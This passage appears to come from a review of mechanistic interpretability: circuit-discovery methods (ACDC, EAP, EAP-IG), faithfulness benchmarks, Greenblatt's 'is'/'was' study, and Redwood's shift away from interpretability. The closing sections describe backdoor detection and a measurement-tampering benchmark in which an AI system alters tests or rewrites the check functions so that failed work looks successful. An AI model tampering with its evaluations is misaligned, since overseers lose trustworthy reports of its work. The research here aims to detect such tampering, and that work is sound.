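At a threshold of 0.1, each order produces a circuit that does the task well but leaves out a head that the model uses. Conmy and colleagues found the same problem in a toy transformer whose MLP responded if either of two heads was active, where ACDC kept only one of the heads. In their real experiments they usually tested later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first. On the induction task they got better results by starting with the lower-numbered heads, even though heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer.

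Conmy's early post describes a different failure. Suppose five heads each add 1 to the output and the threshold is 2. Cutting any one head changes the output by only 1, so the algorithm discards all five and finds no circuit. Conmy noted that such failures happen when a behaviour is spread over many parts. Shlegeris suspected that most of what language models do is spread out in this way.

### Tests against circuits that people had found

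Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on five tasks for which a circuit was already available. Three were IOI, greater-than and a docstring task, in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function with the right variable name. The other two used tiny transformers that a compiler called Tracr had built from known programs, one that reversed a list and one that calculated the proportion of x's so far in a sequence.

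They compared ACDC with two methods they adapted from research on pruning and probing networks. Subnetwork Probing learns which components to switch off, using gradient descent to balance accuracy against size. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) uses gradients to rank the components and keeps the highest-ranked ones.

Each method can produce larger or smaller circuits, so the team tried many settings. For each setting, they calculated the share of the known circuit's connections that the method found and the share of all other connections that it wrongly included. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it measures how well the method did. An area of 1 is perfect, and guessing gives about 0.5.

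| Task | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP | ACDC with the task's own metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| IOI | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Greater-than | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

ACDC scored best on all three tasks when it used KL divergence (the first three columns of scores). It did much worse on IOI when it used the logit difference and on greater-than when it used the probability difference. On the compiled programs, where KL divergence does not apply, it scored 0.68 for proportions and 0.20 for reversing a list. When the team replaced values with zeros instead of values from other inputs, ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly, but its score on IOI with KL divergence fell to 0.54.

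The best-known result comes from a single run on the greater-than task, in which ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. All 68 belonged to the circuit that Hanna and colleagues had found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. But the team's version of the hand-found circuit had 262 connections, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them. Some of the connections it missed may not matter, since later tests showed that about half of that circuit's connections were unnecessary.

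This run also used the probability difference, the metric with which ACDC scored only 0.46 over the full range of thresholds, though the team drew its curves pessimistically, which lowers that figure somewhat. This run's result shows what ACDC can do with a good threshold, but not what a researcher could expect without a known circuit to check against.

For IOI, one run took eight minutes on a single high-end graphics processor and kept nine heads, all among the 26 in the original circuit. Induction had no agreed list of connections to compare with, so the team measured how well circuits of different sizes matched the model. ACDC had a slight advantage once circuits had more than 20 connections.

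The researchers also shuffled models' weights so that the models could no longer do the task. A good method should then find no working circuit. Subnetwork Probing and HISP sometimes found one anyway, especially when they replaced values with zeros, which suggests that they are more likely than ACDC to report circuits that don't exist.

ACDC also helped with a behaviour nobody had yet explained. In a hackathon project, Chris Mathwin and others used it to study how GPT-2 small continues "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". The circuit relied more on MLPs than the IOI circuit did, and important information passed through the word "is", which has nothing to do with gender. The group then found that the attention patterns in ordinary runs fitted this account.

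### What the search misses

ACDC tends to miss components that work against the behaviour. The IOI circuit's negative name movers lower the score of the correct name, so cutting them improves the logit difference, and ACDC never found them when it used that metric. KL divergence should make them easier to find because it penalises any change from the full model, but ACDC still found them only at a very low threshold. At that threshold it kept 443 connections, including some from many heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified.

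Rewarding performance can also produce circuits that describe the model poorly because they do a task much better than it does. On IOI, some circuits in these experiments had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for GPT-2 small on the same sentences.

Computing time was another problem. ACDC runs the model at least once for each connection, and the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. The eight-minute IOI run had not separated the queries, keys and values. Some of the larger runs took several hours, even though the model was small by 2023 standards.

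The most basic difficulty is that hand-found circuits are an unreliable standard for judging ACDC. In the docstring task, ACDC found a circuit of 34 connections that was very similar to the hand-found circuit of 37. The average logit difference in favour of the right variable was 0.48 for the full model, but −1.6 for the hand-found circuit and −1.7 for the ACDC circuit, so both circuits favoured a wrong answer. Another ACDC circuit, with 98 connections, scored 0.32, much closer to the model. ACDC also included a head that the original researchers had left out of their main circuit and later added to improve it.

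Atkinson thought ACDC was valuable less for its algorithm than for framing circuit discovery as a task that a program could do and that researchers could score against known answers. Researchers soon found it easier to replace the algorithm than to find better answers to score it against.

### Estimating every connection at once

Within six months, Conmy had helped to develop a faster method. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of patching each connection instead of measuring it. If *e* is the value on a connection and L is the metric, then

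estimated effect = (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

The derivative gives the slope of the metric at the clean value, and the formula assumes that this slope stays constant between the clean and corrupted values. Estimating the effects of every connection in the model requires one run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass, which computes all the derivatives together. The researcher then keeps the connections with the largest estimated effects.

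EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of the three language tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. This was surprising because EAP's estimates of patching effects were poor. In the docstring model, they explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice as large. Syed and colleagues recommended running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections, which worked better than EAP alone on the docstring task.

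The formula also fails when the slope is zero at the clean value. This rules out KL divergence as the metric, since it is at its minimum when nothing has changed. A zero slope can also hide important connections. Suppose the metric equals *e* until *e* reaches 1 and then stays at 1. If the clean value is 3 and the corrupted value is 0, patching lowers the metric by 1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

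A variant called EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) reduces this problem by averaging the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean cases. In the example, the slope is 1 at 0.3 and 0.9, and 0 at 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7. The average is 0.4, which gives an estimated change of −1.2, much closer to the true value of −1. EAP-IG needs only a few more passes through the model.

EAP-IG has become a common choice. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses it to compare circuit sizes, and reports the size needed to reach several levels of faithfulness instead of choosing one cutoff. Other researchers have tried training a program to do the search. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single program that prunes GPT-2 small for 12 behaviours and also works on one that was not in its training.

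### What does a faithfulness score measure?

A faster search is useful only if researchers can recognise a good circuit. The usual test is still faithfulness, or how closely the circuit matches the full model, which Wang and colleagues had measured for IOI. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies, including those on IOI, greater-than and ACDC, and found that each had used a different method.

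These differences had large effects. In the original test, the IOI circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested it again while varying whether they replaced whole components or single connections, where the replacement values came from, and whether they distinguished between positions in the sentence. Some combinations gave scores above 100%. Others gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The combination closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed gave a median score well above 100%.

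Averaging the logit differences before calculating the percentage gave a lower score than calculating a percentage for each prompt and averaging those. The scores varied greatly between prompts, as they had when Variengien scrubbed the same circuit.

Miller and colleagues then explained ACDC's poor results on the compiled programs. In the program that calculates proportions, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary if its value is replaced with one from another input, because nothing changes, but replacing the value with zero erases the positions and makes the connection look essential. Conmy and colleagues had searched with values from other inputs but judged the results against an answer key that assumed zeros. With a matching key, ACDC and connection-level versions of the two rival methods all scored perfectly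 on both programs.

This means that ACDC's worst results are largely not the algorithm's fault. It also shows that the correct circuit for a set of prompts depends on what the researcher wants to explain. A researcher who wants to explain how GPT-2 small chooses between two names can use replacements that still lead it to predict a name, but one who also wants to explain why it predicts a name at all needs replacements that do not.

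Even when the method of replacement is fixed, ACDC may not find a unique circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, and the team varied how common the tokens were in the training data. The 75 resulting circuits differed depending on how common the tokens were, as if the models handled rare and common tokens differently.

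But the circuits worked about equally well on one another's tokens. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most token groups kept at least 99% of the circuit's performance. Repeated searches with equally common tokens also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues concluded that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections, much as it picked A or B in the five-connection example. They also ran their tests on small transformers that did use two mechanisms, and the tests detected the difference.

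They also found a reason earlier studies could have missed this. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of its components, not just the ones the search selected. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Where ACDC ranks now

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a common benchmark for these methods, with models from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Besides IOI, it includes arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. To avoid favouring one circuit size, they measured faithfulness *f* for circuits containing different shares *k* of the model's connections. One of their two scores is

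CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

where C_k is the circuit of size *k*. A score of 0 means that circuits of every size match the full model, and random circuits score about 0.7.

EAP-IG had the best average performance. ACDC was not in the main comparison, but the benchmark included exact edge patching, which measures the effect of each connection separately instead of making cumulative cuts. On IOI, exact patching had the best score for GPT-2 small, 0.02, but scored 0.49 for the 500-million-parameter Qwen 2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.01 or 0.02 depending on the version. Exact patching was so slow that the team could not run it on the two larger models and had to use fewer examples on the others, which may explain some of the poor results.

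Three teams tried to improve on these results at a shared task in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, reported that it helped to combine the scores of several methods and to remove connections that seemed helpful in some samples and harmful in others. IOI left little room for improvement, since the best scores were between 0.01 and 0.03 for all four models. There was more room on the hardest science questions, where the best score was 0.18.

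These scores are a poor measure of how well a method finds very small circuits. The integral gives equal weight to equal ranges of *k*, so circuits with more than 10% of the connections account for nine-tenths of it. ACDC's greater-than circuit had about 0.2% of the connections. A method can therefore do well on this benchmark without finding a circuit small enough for a person to understand.

A direct comparison at smaller sizes came in October 2026. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge-SP, a version of Subnetwork Probing for connections, and made each produce circuits of the same size as a known one. They then measured how often the circuits gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts, except for greater-than, where they counted valid years. The results for four language tasks, including predicting a letter in an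 acronym, were:

| Task | Known circuit | ACDC | EAP | EAP-IG | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99.0% | 94.7% | 90.5% | 98.1% | 85.6% |
| Greater-than | 99.7% | 98.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Docstring | 34.0% | 36.0% | 27.9% | 34.5% | 37.2% |
| Acronym | 87.7% | 85.5% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 33.1% |

Across 14 tasks, ten of them in small models built to contain known circuits, ACDC beat EAP on 11, lost to EAP-IG on 12, and was roughly level with Edge-SP. Syed and colleagues had found EAP better than ACDC, probably because they scored circuits by their agreement with hand-found circuits rather than with the model. ACDC is therefore still a respectable method on small models, but EAP-IG is usually faster and better.

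Geng and colleagues also tested whether faithfulness scores select the better of two circuits. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that the same method had found for the same language task. When they replaced the signals around each circuit with values from other prompts, the circuit with the better KL-based score did worse on new prompts in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. They argued that these replacements change the conditions in which a circuit works, so a circuit may score better because it works well with the replacements. In 100 selected cases where the score had picked the wrong circuit, they restored some of the original signals, making up to 50 attempts per case, and reversed the choice in 96.

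The problem is often small. Among these pairs, a wrong choice lowered performance by only one or two percentage points on average, though the drop was almost 12 points for Edge-SP with zeros as replacements. Geng and colleagues judged which circuit was better by its performance on new prompts, also with the signals outside the circuit replaced, so their standard has some of the same weaknesses as the score they criticised.

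Researchers have responded by holding circuits to stricter standards. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates circuits in six ways, including whether repeated searches find the same one, because relying on a single measure can reverse the ranking of methods. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops searches with a mathematical guarantee that a circuit stays faithful across a range of replacement values, not just the values tested.

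For short, well-defined tasks like IOI, the search is no longer the main bottleneck. A few passes through the model are now enough to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, but many other circuits may do so equally well, and the scores give little help in choosing between them. The search still needs improvement for other tasks, such as the harder science questions. None of these methods explains what the components of a circuit do.

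## The unpublished study of how models choose between "is" and "was"

Researchers chose to study how models predict indirect objects, later years and Python variable names because a short rule gives the right answer in each case. At Redwood in 2022, Ryan Greenblatt studied a behaviour with no such rule. He looked at how small language models predict whether "is" or "was" is more likely to come next. He never published most of this work, but it was one reason Redwood became less keen on interpretability.

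The REMIX announcement had mentioned early results, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt later described the study in more detail on Redwood's podcast.

### Why this behaviour

A model's loss is an average over every token it predicts, so a common, difficult choice accounts for more of the loss than a rare or easy one. Shlegeris said choosing between "is" and "was" made up a relatively large part of the loss, and called it a "semi-randomly-selected big effect". Sentences like the one about John and Mary, by contrast, hardly ever occur in web text.

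Selecting a behaviour for its importance avoids a bias towards what is easy to study, but the behaviour may still be atypical. Almost anything in a text can hint at its tense, including dates, other verbs and whether it reads like a news report or a manual. Greenblatt recognised that a lot of unrelated information would therefore affect the choice. The same models may have neater ways of making other predictions that matter just as much to the loss.

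### Splitting a prediction into orders

Greenblatt studied models with two to four layers and rewrote their predictions as sums of terms. First-order terms are the effects of single words, second-order terms are what pairs of words add beyond their separate effects, and so on for larger groups. He read a lot of web text, plotted the second- and third-order terms, and tried to work out what each term did and which ones he could simplify or drop.

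Redwood did publish a general version of the mathematics. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, showed how to split any function into terms like these, and thanked Greenblatt and Joe Benton for earlier unpublished work. Their method compares a text with versions of it in which random words replace some of the originals. If the replacements are independent of one another, the second-order term for words *x* and *y* is

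interaction(x, y) = f(x, y) − E[f(x, Y)] − E[f(X, y)] + E[f(X, Y)]

where X and Y are random replacements and E means the average over them.

In this example with made-up numbers, the text is "Yesterday he said it", and f is the model's score for "was" minus its score for "is". With random words in all four places, f averages −0.2, a slight preference for "is". Keeping only "Yesterday" raises the average to 0.9, so the first-order term for "Yesterday" is 1.1. Keeping only "said" raises it to 0.6, so that term is 0.8.

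If the two effects simply added up, keeping both words would give 1.7. Suppose it gives only 1.1, because either word is enough to suggest the past. The second-order term is then 1.1 − 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.6. The full sum might look like this:

| Order | Number of terms | Made-up values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Average over random text −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 4 | "Yesterday" +1.1, "he" +0.1, "said" +0.8, "it" −0.1 | +1.9 |
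| 2 | 6 | "Yesterday" with "said" −0.6, "said" with "it" +0.2, other pairs 0 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 4 | "Yesterday", "said" and "it" +0.1, other groups 0 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | All four words 0 | 0 |

The result is 1.4, or odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of "was". The first-order terms alone give 1.7, or about 5.5 to 1, which predicts the right word but overstates the model's confidence.

MacLeod and colleagues hoped that most terms would be zero or negligible, which would leave a short explanation. If they aren't, the number of terms soon becomes unmanageable:

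| Length of text | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order | Fifth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 words | 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 4,845 | 15,504 |
| 100 words | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 3,921,225 | 75,287,520 |

These figures are for a single text. A general account would have to cover every word that might occur. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000 possible first-order effects, 2.5 billion for ordered pairs and 125 trillion for ordered triples, without counting differences in position. Greenblatt said that even computing the fifth-order terms efficiently enough was tricky, and Redwood worked hard on code for it.

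Ordinary transformers also contain steps that don't split neatly into separate terms. For example, attention uses exponentials to turn scores into weights, so the weight on one word depends on all the others. Greenblatt made more progress with what he called polynomial language models. A polynomial contains only sums and products, so one can multiply out the brackets. If *x* and *y* are the contributions of two words, a step that squares their sum gives exactly x² + 2xy + y². The terms x² and y² each depend on one word, while 2xy depends on both. But a second squaring step can create interactions among four words, and a third among eight.

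### Cumulants and the Alignment Research Center

Greenblatt also led Redwood's research on cumulants, which do for averages roughly what these orders do for a single text. The first cumulant of a quantity is its mean. For two quantities, the next is their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together. Higher cumulants measure patterns among three or more quantities that the lower ones don't account for. For two quantities,

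E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 20% of passages mention a past date and 50% contain a past-tense verb. If the two were unrelated, 10% of passages would have both. If 16% actually do, that share is the sum of two terms, the 0.10 from above and a covariance of 0.06. The corresponding sum has five terms for three quantities and 115,975 for ten, one for each way of dividing the quantities into groups.

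The idea of using this to explain neural networks came from Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studied a kind of reasoning that mathematicians use when they can't prove something. They start by assuming that two things are unrelated, then revise their estimate if they find a connection.

Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the first guess for the probability that both numbers in a pair are prime is 1/(ln N)². Accounting for the known connections between the two numbers raises this by about 30%. For pairs that differ by 1, the same first guess is badly wrong, because one of the two numbers is always even.

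To explain a neural network's behaviour, one can start by treating its internal values as unrelated and then add the correlations that matter. A short list that accounted for the behaviour would be a good explanation. Christiano and colleagues thought that checking every case separately also explains a fact, but badly, because the explanation then contains as many coincidences as the fact.

They also proposed an algorithm, cumulant propagation, that carries means and correlations through a network without running it on any input. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* used a later version to estimate the average output of networks with random weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of ordinary sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

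Training makes the problem harder because it can make particular higher-order correlations much more important. ARC suspects that the algorithm will need some kind of advice about which ones to track. Greenblatt had been working on trained models without such advice. He later thought he had been "silly" about cumulants, though he still saw something interesting in them, and that he had spent too long on infrastructure.

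### What he found

Greenblatt found a very large number of small heuristics. For example, one model attended somewhat more to capitalised words, and another effect then subtracted from this. Some of the prediction came from adding up the effects of single words, with second- and third-order terms correcting the total. In models with MLPs, these layers added further calculations that he couldn't summarise. He called it all "just a huge mess" and saw no obvious way to reproduce the model's statistics except by training another model.

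Greenblatt concluded that researchers can easily mistake part of an explanation for the whole. Suppose one mechanism provides 5% of a model's ability to choose between "is" and "was", and 95 others provide 1% each. Strengthening the first mechanism would change the model's prediction as expected, and a researcher could correctly call it the most important one. But that mechanism would explain only 5% of the behaviour. Greenblatt complained that researchers often don't report what fraction of the effect their mechanism accounts for.

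Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues discussed this problem in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), using induction heads as an example. Shlegeris guessed that replacing such a head with a simple program that only continues repeated patterns would recover about 10–20% of the head's contribution to performance. Greenblatt agreed, citing the causal scrubbing results, in which the textbook mechanism had scored 35% on text where induction tends to help. These heads do continue repeated patterns, but much of their usefulness seems to come from something else.

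Nanda's best counterexample was a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of words the model is about to repeat. Nanda's team could explain 77% of the head's effect across ordinary text. A more specific account of what the head looks for explained only 30–40%. Redwood's more detailed accounts of its parenthesis model had similarly scored lower.

Nanda also pointed out that a low share doesn't always mean a mechanism is missing, because replacing internal values can disturb other parts of the model. Shlegeris saw no reason to blame the replacements when the explanation itself might be wrong. They agreed more about what models are like, since Nanda also expected "a big stack of boring heuristics". But Nanda thought explaining an important part of a behaviour could still be useful.

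### Is the model complicated, or only the description?

Finding a real mechanism is different from explaining a large share of the effect, whatever the "is" and "was" study found. The claim that language models mostly work through many small heuristics depends much more on the study, and the evidence for it is thin. Without published data, nobody else can check how many heuristics there were, how much each contributed or how much Greenblatt left unexplained. He said he had got "moderately far" and no longer remembered all the details.

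The models were also small, and some were custom-built. A model with two layers may have to rely on crude word statistics, where a larger one could first detect that the text is a story set in the past. Greenblatt accepted that his results might not fully transfer, though he thought larger models were mostly no easier to understand.

A bigger problem is that the method can make a simple rule look complicated. In *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, a companion post to the 2023 paper, MacLeod and colleagues considered a program that detects whether a sentence is in French. Changing one word of a long sentence barely changes the program's output, because the other words still indicate the language.

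Suppose such a program answers "French" if at least six words out of ten are French, and all the replacement words are English. For a sentence of ten French words, every term from the first order to the fifth is then zero. The sixth order has 210 terms, each equal to 1, and the higher orders cancel nearly all of them. The terms look complicated even though the rule is simple. The same is true of tense, because a text usually signals it many times.

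Greenblatt had similar doubts. He wasn't sure that his approach used the right level of abstraction, though he didn't think other methods of the time were obviously better. He thought splitting predictions into orders might be "not native to the way that models work". He considered training a decoder to interpret a model's internal values more promising, but expected that to be very hard.

There may also be no level at which a neural network can be described compactly. Biologists can treat a protein as a unit because its parts are attached and interact far more with one another than with anything else. Shlegeris doubted that neural networks contain anything comparable. Greenblatt's study can't settle this, because failing to find a compact description by one method is weak evidence that none exists.

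### What published studies have found

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) indirectly supports Greenblatt's picture. It proposes that models learn their abilities in small, separate pieces and that larger models learn more of these pieces. The loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes, as expected if many pieces contributed to each prediction, though on a few tokens it fell all at once. But this evidence comes from comparing performance without examining the mechanisms, and some of the sudden drops may be noise.

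In the closest published study, *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 small needs to choose between forms such as "walk", "walks" and "walked". For simple sentences about one named person, 12 of the 144 heads chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 70% for the full model. For the past tense, 55 heads chose correctly 63% of the time, compared with 86% for the full model. With all the complications combined, it took 125 heads to reach 80%, while the full model made no mistakes.

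This fits the idea that the choice is spread widely, but Africa warned that the search might have missed heads that matter only in combination. Several of the circuits did barely better than guessing, which would be right half the time. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a more general version of the problem, in which a search for the circuit behind next-token prediction may mark the entire model as important.

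Some parts of next-token prediction are much simpler. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) reports that very small parts of a model are necessary and sufficient for predictions based only on the current token, which resemble one kind of first-order term. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tried to predict models' top choices with rules based on short word sequences in their training data. The best rules agreed with the model 79% of the time on simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia. This agreement shows that much of a model's output follows fairly simple statistics, but not how the model computes it.

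Neurons may also be better units than words for describing what happens inside a model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break a model's internal values into simpler parts.

Neurons also worked well for arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reported finding what they called a "bag of heuristics". When Llama 3 8B works out 226 − 68, for example, one neuron raises the scores of answers between 150 and 180. Others respond to different numerical patterns, and together they favour 158. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough for the model to do well. The researchers sorted 91% of these neurons into a few types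 of heuristic.

So a behaviour can depend on thousands of small rules and still have a fairly compact description. The 91% is a share of neurons, though, and doesn't measure how much of the model's performance the rules explain. Arithmetic is also unusually easy to study this way. Each problem has two numbers and an operator, so Nikankin and colleagues could plot a neuron's activity on a grid of all possible number pairs and see its pattern, which can't be done with the text before an "is" or a "was".

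## Redwood's decision to stop, December 2022 to late 2023

The study of "is" and "was" was one of several things that had lowered Redwood's opinion of interpretability by the end of 2022. Redwood seems to have stopped its interpretability work gradually, and no single date marks the decision. The best evidence for the sequence of events is a few dated documents and what Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled in the podcast they recorded in 2025.

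| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2022 | Redwood announces REMIX and calls mechanistic interpretability one of the most promising ways to help prevent an AI takeover | Written at the time |
| 3 December 2022 | Redwood publishes causal scrubbing | Written at the time |
| About December 2022 | Shlegeris grows sceptical during a week's break in the bootcamp | Recalled in 2025 |
| January 2023 | Most residents are due to arrive | Redwood's plan from October |
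| End of March 2023 | Critics report that Redwood is moving away from interpretability and will not pursue it beyond the next six months | The critics' understanding at the time |
| First half of 2023 | Redwood looks for other uses of model internals | Recalled in 2025 |
| August 2023 | Redwood publishes a benchmark on measurement tampering | Written at the time |

Greenblatt's and Shlegeris's memories don't fully match the documents or each other. Greenblatt recalled that "certainly prior to REMIX we were already much more pessimistic". If he meant before the first residents came in December, Redwood's leaders lost much of their confidence within weeks of advertising the programme. Shlegeris recalled changing his mind slightly later, during the bootcamp. He remembered walking around the empty classroom where he had been giving talks and wondering whether interpretability deserved so much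 of Redwood's effort.

Both could be right if Greenblatt was thinking of the large January cohort. The October announcement also conflicts with their memories less than it seems to. Shlegeris had included his reservations in it, and he remembered asking himself in December whether interpretability was as promising as Redwood had believed a year earlier. Interpretability could have come to look much less promising than it had then and still better than the alternatives.

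The break was probably the Christmas holiday, in which case most of the residents started after Redwood's chief technology officer had begun to doubt the research they were coming to do. Going ahead was still defensible. Cancelling would have let down dozens of people at short notice, the residency was partly meant to train them, and it could also have tested the doubts by producing more examples. But a programme started amid such doubts needs to be worthwhile even if its sponsor soon drops the subject, and in March the critics questioned whether REMIX was.

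When Thomas, then chief executive, listed his disagreements with the critics, he didn't dispute their account of the change. Their six months would have run to the end of September. By then Redwood had moved most of its effort elsewhere, although its papers on path patching and on splitting predictions into orders came out during 2023.

### Why they lost confidence

Redwood had used causal scrubbing to score explanations, and the widely accepted ones scored badly. Shlegeris said that he and his colleagues had thought some of these explanations were good, and that the results "kind of shook us a little". During the December break he also thought about what the scores meant. Redwood had more reason than most to find them discouraging, because it hoped to detect deception, which could be in whatever an explanation left out.

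Greenblatt also felt that published papers had misled him and his colleagues. The papers had given him the impression that researchers understood more than they did and had tested their hypotheses more thoroughly than they had. He said that some papers had specific flaws and others just gave the wrong impression, and he acknowledged that he and his colleagues might have read them carelessly. There is some evidence from the time that Redwood's leaders held this view, since the critics had heard that some leaders thought papers by other alignment organisations, including Anthropic, made false claims.

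Redwood's own work had the same problem, because its circuit for indirect object identification had done much better in the original test than under causal scrubbing. This makes the complaint against other researchers weaker, but it is also more reason for doubt. If a careful team could overestimate its own explanation, readers were likely to overestimate the explanations in other people's papers.

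Redwood had also hoped to make more progress in a year. Greenblatt said they didn't feel they were advancing the state of the art, which didn't seem very high to begin with. This was too harsh by the field's standards, since the IOI study soon became the field's best-known example of interpretability work. But Redwood was comparing its results with what it would need to check a model for deception, and explaining one more task well made little difference to that goal.

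Temperament also played a part. Shlegeris thought he and Greenblatt had "more negativity in our hearts" than Neel Nanda or Anthropic's interpretability team. He said that Nanda looked for papers that showed something good happening, an approach Shlegeris considered constructive. He and Greenblatt had really hoped to explain how a model chooses between "is" and "was", and they were annoyed when they couldn't. When a field fails to reach one goal and adopts a more modest one, they like to keep track of the change.

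The reason that most directly affected their later work came from asking what interpretability was for. Shlegeris and Greenblatt listed problems that seemed impossible to solve without examining or changing a model's internals. For many of these, the obvious first project didn't involve explaining the model to a human. Greenblatt said there was very often an easier way to reach any specific goal, or at least one that required much less ambitious interpretability.

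Greenblatt later saw support for this in auditing games, in which researchers look for a problem that others have deliberately trained into a model. In work by Sam Marks and others at Anthropic, noticing which individual features were active had been enough. Greenblatt suspected that weak, quickly built tools would have worked just as well. This evidence came too late to influence the decision, but it is the kind of result that Redwood's argument predicts.

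Redwood had given up on detailed, human-readable explanations as the way to use a model's internals, but it went on studying the internals. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), written outside Redwood, argues that whatever one wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it. Its suggestion that Redwood stopped for this reason is close but too broad. In a December 2023 debate with Nanda and colleagues, Greenblatt was only "somewhat skeptical" even of detailed explanations, and he called the field a reasonable bet for some resources.

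### Looking for problems where internals would help

In the first half of 2023, Redwood looked for tasks on which methods that use a model's internals should beat black-box methods, which use only its inputs and outputs. Shlegeris and Greenblatt tried to work out why black-box methods would fail on future AI systems, and then to build test cases where they would fail for the same reason. They had also become stricter about comparing every new method with the best simple one, though Greenblatt thought this might have come slightly later.

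One project was to detect backdoors while a model is running. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, deliberately trained into a model, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Redwood began with complicated methods, some of them based on ideas from causal scrubbing, but simple baselines did better. Greenblatt regretted that they took so long to learn this. He also found the existing research on backdoors surprisingly messy.

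They also considered consistency losses, which penalise a model during training when its answers are inconsistent with each other. For example, a model that gives a statement a 70% chance of being true should give its negation 30%, and a consistency loss would penalise it for answering 60%. One attraction of this method is that it doesn't require anyone to know whether the statement is true. Redwood wrote several documents about the idea but never found an experiment it was excited about. Greenblatt still considered the area promising in 2025.

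These projects were a reasonable response to the doubts in December about whether explanations had a clear use, because they started from a use and compared methods. Shlegeris's main regret was that the team looked for tasks that should be impossible for black-box methods, which led them to strange and abstract test cases. He thought they should have settled for tasks where using a model's internals seemed likely to give some advantage, for whatever reason.

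### Detecting tampered measurements

The third project produced *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), which studied what happens when an AI system interferes with the evidence people use to judge its work. For example, a programming assistant rewarded for passing tests might alter the tests so that they always pass. The people training it would then reward it for code that seemed to work but didn't.

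The benchmark poses this problem as a classification task. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome, which the researchers hide during training. In the trusted part of the data, the measurements always match the outcome. This represents situations that people understand well enough to rule out tampering. In the untrusted part, some examples with all-positive measurements have a good outcome (real positives) and others have a bad one (fake positives). The task is to tell these apart without having seen a labelled fake positive.

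In the simplest dataset, each text is a short Python program about a vault, a list that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each run code that can change the vault. Three checks then report the highest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed description of the contents includes the word "Diamond".

In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the functions that report shine and print the description. The robber then takes the diamond. All three checks are positive, but only the rock is left. If the protector had only added the rock, the hardness check alone would have been positive.

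This dataset had 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted programs for training. About 40% of the untrusted programs were real positives and 10% were fakes, so one in five of those that looked successful was fake. A 350-million-parameter model learned to predict the results of the checks well. The researchers then tried to turn this predictor into a tampering detector, assuming that a model that can predict those results may also represent whether the diamond is there.

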